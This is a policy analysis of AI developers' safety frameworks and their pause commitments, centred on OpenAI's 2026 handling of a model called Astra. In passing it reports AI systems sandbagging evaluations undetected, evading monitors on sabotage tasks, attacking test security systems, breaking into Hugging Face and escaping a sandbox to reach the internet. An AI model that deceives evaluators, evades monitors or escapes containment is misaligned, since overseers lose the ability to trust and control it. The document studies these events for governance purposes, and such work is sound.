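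A critic could object that such rubrics are modelled on the Western practice of publishing voluntary policies, and so mark down developers in countries that rely more on regulation. The institute included its account of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, and that account contains no binding rule on risk treatment that could replace a framework.

Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release open weights, because their customers decide how to deploy the models and can add their own safety controls. This is a fair reason for having fewer filters, but not for having no framework. The guidance Z.ai helped write for open-weight models shows that a developer can still set rules for whether to release them.

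### The charge that four developers weakened their pledges

Reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The appendix gives the wording on which the criticism is based.

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Wording by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
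| Anthropic | Pause whenever its safety procedures can't keep up with its models | Delay "as needed", until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models whose risk after safeguards is "medium" or below | Halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards; requirements may change if a rival's are weaker |
| Google DeepMind | Version 1.0: it "would put on hold" deployment or development. Version 2.0: its response "may involve" doing so | Versions 3.0 and 3.1: no commitment, in the institute's reading |
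| Meta | "Stop development" at Critical; "Do not release" at High | "Develop with Mitigations"; "Deploy with mitigations" |

The evidence against Meta is the clearest. METR's comparison quotes Meta's two orders to stop, but Meta replaced both in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of 7 April 2026. Microsoft's clause is now the plainest order to pause among the American companies, unless Microsoft has changed it since METR quoted it.

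Meta's revision made other parts of its framework more specific. The company now names classifiers, rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity controls and logging among its safeguards against cyber misuse. Its safeguards must withstand the attackers it can realistically expect, including people who retrain a model after an open release. For chemical and biological risks, however, Meta does not disclose which test results would put a model over a threshold, so an outsider could not tell how it would classify the model in the running example.

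The case against OpenAI is weaker. Its old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already deploy a dangerous model once it had reduced the risk to medium. But the current rule is less precise, because it requires only that OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risk and no longer names the level that can remain.

One reviewer went too far in extending the charge to "all the developers", arguing that none has to apply its rules strictly if competitors don't. G42 and Microsoft, which the index doesn't cover, have pause clauses that make no exception for what competitors do.

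Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who served on the panel, goes further. In a statement on the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he claims that companies plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The revised frameworks give companies more room to release a risky model, but the wording quoted from them contains no plan to release a model the companies know is unsafe.

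Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. This is a good reason to check the evidence before relying on the grades. Whatever one thinks of the panel, the wording in the appendix supports the narrower charge that the four companies have given themselves more discretion.

### How the three methods treat the same wording

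The table sets METR's checklist beside SaferAI's scores for commitments to pause and the institute's grades.

| Company | METR: elements present, out of nine | METR: halt conditions | SaferAI: commitment to pause | Future of Life Institute: Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | Deployment and development | 50% | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | Deployment and development | 10% | C |
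| Meta | 9 | Deployment and development | 50% | C- |
| xAI | 6 | Deployment | 50% | D |
| G42 | 9 | Deployment and development | 25% | Not graded |
| Naver | 5 | Deployment | 10% | Not graded |

For Anthropic and Meta, some of the disagreement arises because the Future of Life Institute read newer versions of their frameworks. Google is a better comparison because all three assessors read version 3.0 of its framework. METR found conditions for halting both deployment and development, and quoted the same passage as evidence for each. SaferAI gave Google 10%. The institute found no commitment to pause.

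Each reading is defensible. The passage lists conditions under which Google will accept a model's risk. METR treats these as conditions for stopping, while the institute looked for a promise to stop. SaferAI's low score falls between the two. A reader who saw only METR's tick would think Google's commitment was as firm as Microsoft's.

A check for whether a framework covers a topic is most reliable when the topic is absent. Naver's missing tick for weight security is a solid result because it doesn't depend on how generously someone reads the framework. A tick shows only that a company has written something on the subject.

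Of the three methods, scoring by criterion comes closest to measuring specificity. It can distinguish NVIDIA's one sentence on security from Amazon's paragraphs, and readers can check the score against the quotation. The score still depends on how the assessor defines the criterion. SaferAI gave xAI 50% for pausing based on the wording of the commitment, while the panel asked whether anyone at xAI had the authority to enforce it.

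A panel is most useful for judging that question of authority, since a precise rule does little if nobody has to apply it. But a single letter grade for the whole domain can't show how precise the rules are. Z.ai, which has no framework, is one step below xAI, which has two numerical pass marks. Anthropic has the top grade after giving up the most detailed pause rule any of these companies had written. A reader would learn more about whether a company would withhold the model in the running example from one of METR's quotations than from any of the grades.

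## Whether specific wording constrains developers in practice

Checklists, scores and grades assess what a framework contains, but they can't show whether a company would have behaved differently under a vaguer text. That can be tested only when a developer reaches one of its own thresholds and has something to lose by complying. OpenAI was in this position in August 2026, when its evaluations of Astra meant it had to apply its own rule on Critical cyber capability.

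### Reasons to specify safeguards in advance

According to Stelling and colleagues, vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it has kept its word.

xAI and Google illustrate the first difficulty. Anyone who knows a model's score can use xAI's pass mark to work out whether xAI should release it, but a reader of Google's framework has little idea what the company's reviewers will decide.

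Judging whether safeguards are adequate is most useful when done early. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices partly by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can do the same, because some of the possible harms are irreversible. A biologist who finds a flaw in a published plan can warn the company while there is still time to fix it, but the warning may come too late if the company first reveals its safeguards on launch day.

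Specific wording also makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models whose risk scored "high" or below after mitigation. The 2025 version dropped that limit and called for specified safeguards instead. Critics can point to the change because the old rule named a level. They could not have done so if both versions had promised only "appropriate caution".

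Most developers keep much discretion over their biggest decisions. Stelling and colleagues find phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied even to pausing development, often without a clear statement of who decides or who can veto. They accept that this may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but conclude that current frameworks work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than for outsiders to hold them to account.

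### Reasons to wait

Google says it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose specific mitigations when a model reaches a threshold, "informed by the threat landscape at that time". OpenAI similarly calls its own list of safeguards illustrative.

Some of what happened at OpenAI in 2026 supports this. Before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not monitor every training run and model that used tools, and it has since concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. A binding list of safeguards written in 2025 would probably have included the narrower monitoring and relied too heavily on sandboxing, so OpenAI could have complied and still had the breach.

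A 2025 list of safeguards might well also have included reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

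These are good reasons to revise a list often, but weaker reasons to have no list, because many of the controls OpenAI adopted for Astra were familiar. On 7 August OpenAI announced isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption and better protection of model weights. Its 2025 list for High models already included isolation, network segmentation and encryption. OpenAI could have set stricter versions of these as a minimum for Critical models more than a year earlier, and added to them after July.

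Decision rules also go out of date more slowly than tools do. Under the monitoring system OpenAI described on 18 August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is more precise than any halt clause in its Preparedness Framework, and it would still make sense if OpenAI replaced all its monitoring software. A framework could similarly forbid models in training from reaching the internet and let engineers decide how to prevent it.

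OpenAI gives governments much the same advice in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, urging them to establish "consensus safeguards today" and strengthen the rules as capabilities evolve. A company can amend its own policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law, so this approach should be easier for developers than for governments.

### Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI's halt clause depended on a "Critical standard" for safeguards, which the company had not published when the first worrying results came in. OpenAI also required extra safeguards while developing models that were only "forecasted to reach" Critical.

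The table follows OpenAI's own account. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet; also paused some reinforcement learning, including some for Astra, for two weeks |
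| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability; paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements, but that many workloads and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
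| 3 September | Released Astra, with its advanced cyber functions limited to a small group at first |

The evidence for the designation was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. It also discovered two unknown vulnerabilities during a benchmark meant to test it on known ones.

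The safeguards had also improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. In other tests, the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did. OpenAI planned to open advanced cyber work to a few testers first, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme.

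### What the framework required of OpenAI

The exact date the halt clause began to apply is unclear. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, but its Frontier Governance Framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. By that practice, the clause applied from 7 August.

After that date, OpenAI paused the Astra activities that fell short of its new controls and let other work continue. If those controls amounted to the missing Critical standard, OpenAI satisfied the clause almost as soon as it applied. If they didn't, all development should have stopped until OpenAI had a standard. Readers can't tell from the framework which is true, because it doesn't specify what a Critical standard must contain or require OpenAI to publish one.

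| OpenAI's step | What the text required | What it left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the public on 7 August | Nothing at this stage; the duty to disclose results covers major deployments | Whether to announce an uncertain finding |
| Strengthening safeguards before the designation | Work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold | Which safeguards to build |
| Pausing some Astra work | A halt to further development until a Critical standard existed | When the halt began, what counted as development, and what the standard contained |
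| Restarting the large run | Safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk during development | How much evidence was enough |
| Designating Astra as Critical | An assessment against a written definition | How to weigh the evidence as a whole |
| Limiting the cyber functions | Safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk before release | Whether to limit access, and to whom |
| Publishing its reasoning | Information about tests, safeguards and the decision to deploy | What to summarise or redact |

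Someone reading the framework in 2025 could have predicted that a model like Astra would count as Critical and that OpenAI would add safeguards. But "halt further development" suggests a complete stop, and few readers would have expected a partial pause followed by a release 27 days after the first warning.

They also could not easily have judged whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's framework requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but OpenAI's September announcement gives a 91.5% refusal rate without stating the threshold. That rate might be enough, since refusal is only one of several layers, or too low if an attacker can keep trying. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance and so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

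OpenAI also released Astra without first updating the framework for Critical models, although it had expected to do so. The 2025 text says only "we expect to", so this was a missed expectation more than a broken promise. But as a result, OpenAI set the standard and judged its own compliance within the same few weeks, while it had a valuable model to release.

The capability threshold itself did affect OpenAI's actions. The definition was precise enough to test, and OpenAI repeated it almost word for word when explaining its findings in August and September. OpenAI says it applied its strictest security to Astra workloads because the model might be Critical. It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools once it reached that conclusion on 7 August. A company with no threshold would have had less reason to treat Astra differently from the model before it.

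There is less evidence that the halt clause constrained OpenAI. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra, and it would have had strong reasons to pause after such an incident regardless of its framework. OpenAI also held back training for future versions of Astra, which the clause doesn't clearly cover. The breach and the Critical finding came so close together that nobody outside OpenAI can confidently separate their effects.

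### Pauses that no threshold required

Later events suggest an even weaker link between wording and conduct. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Preparedness Framework's halt clauses depend on what a model can do, and none requires a stop because a model has escaped its sandbox.

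Anthropic, a second example, gave up its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026 but later decided to delay pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. The company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

Developers can evidently pause without a rule that compels them to. This discretion is a problem for outsiders because it also lets a company carry on next time, when pausing may do it more harm or the incident may be less embarrassing. OpenAI stresses that its pause hurt it competitively and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

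OpenAI has continued to make its practice more specific but has not finished the revised framework it promised in August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. None of the nine posts listed on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November is a new Preparedness Framework.

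In its post of 18 November, OpenAI says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It considers training without live internet access the responsible approach for frontier models. A new system called Control Room can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures are much more concrete than the halt clause, but because they are described in a blog post, OpenAI could change them without issuing a new version of its framework for critics to compare.

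By 1 December, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were proposing industry-wide limits that would require developers to prove their safeguards are sufficient each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They favour basing the levels on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom reports that OpenAI calculates its published perplexity values with internal code that outsiders can't verify, and that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. A requirement based on perplexity may therefore be hard to test, even though it is numerical. The proposal also doesn't settle how the limits would be enforced.

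Independent assessors could partly make up for vague wording. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four organisations access to internal models, code and monitoring systems. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Assessors with that access could find out what a "Critical standard" means inside the company. They would still have to decide whether the standard was strict enough, unless OpenAI committed to a pass mark first.

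### Evidence from G42, Naver and China

A comparable test of G42's wording would begin with the company announcing that a model had reached G42's biological or cyber threshold. Outsiders could then ask whether G42 had level 2 safeguards in place beforehand, as its framework requires, and whether it had restricted or paused anything. It is unclear whether G42 has ever applied these rules to a dangerous model, so its wording can't yet count as publicly tested.

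Naver has no capability threshold that it could declare crossed. The nearest equivalent would be a published impact assessment, or a service that Naver delayed after a poor safety evaluation. The 2024 framework included an instruction to withhold risky systems, so a delay would have been some evidence that Naver was following it. ASF 2.0 has no such instruction, so the same delay would reflect the managers' judgment more than the text. It is unclear whether Naver has ever held back a service because of a poor safety evaluation.

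In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory has used its framework to classify frontier models, but this doesn't test whether the wording constrains a developer. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is closer to what happened with Astra, but Z.ai had no framework requiring a staged release. The open-weight guidance it helped write appeared three months later, so Z.ai can't have been following it as a published rule, though the guidance may have been based partly on the release.

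### Whether fines encourage vague wording

California's Senate Bill 53 could affect how developers write their frameworks as well as how they follow them. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation could encourage developers to draft vaguely, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

A developer that promises to respond to every serious alarm within 30 minutes and misses that deadline 40 times in a year could face fines of up to $40 million if each failure counted as a violation. A rival that had promised a "timely" response could be slower every time and still argue that it had complied. The fine may therefore discourage specific promises, but this is an inference from how the fine works, and confirming it would take evidence about drafting decisions.

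OpenAI's two documents fit the inference to some extent, because the stricter promise is in the one that OpenAI did not designate as its framework under the California law. That document, the Preparedness Framework, requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical cyber capability. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI did designate, defines its highest cyber tier in almost identical words, but its section on safety mitigations promises only "appropriate" measures. When the remaining risk is too high, that section rules out deployment but does not require OpenAI to halt development.

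OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet baseline legal requirements, and the California law doesn't require a halt clause, which may be why the framework lacks one. The framework's security section is also firmer than the Preparedness Framework on multi-party approval. If OpenAI had mainly been trying to avoid fines, it would probably have kept that section vague too.

A million-dollar fine is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so a developer might worry more about the publicity and having to hand over internal documents. The law's disclosure requirements also limit how vague a framework can be.

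A court may eventually clarify what counts as violating a framework. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It is unclear whether the suit relies on Senate Bill 53. A ruling on violations would give developers a better idea of the legal risk of making a precise promise.
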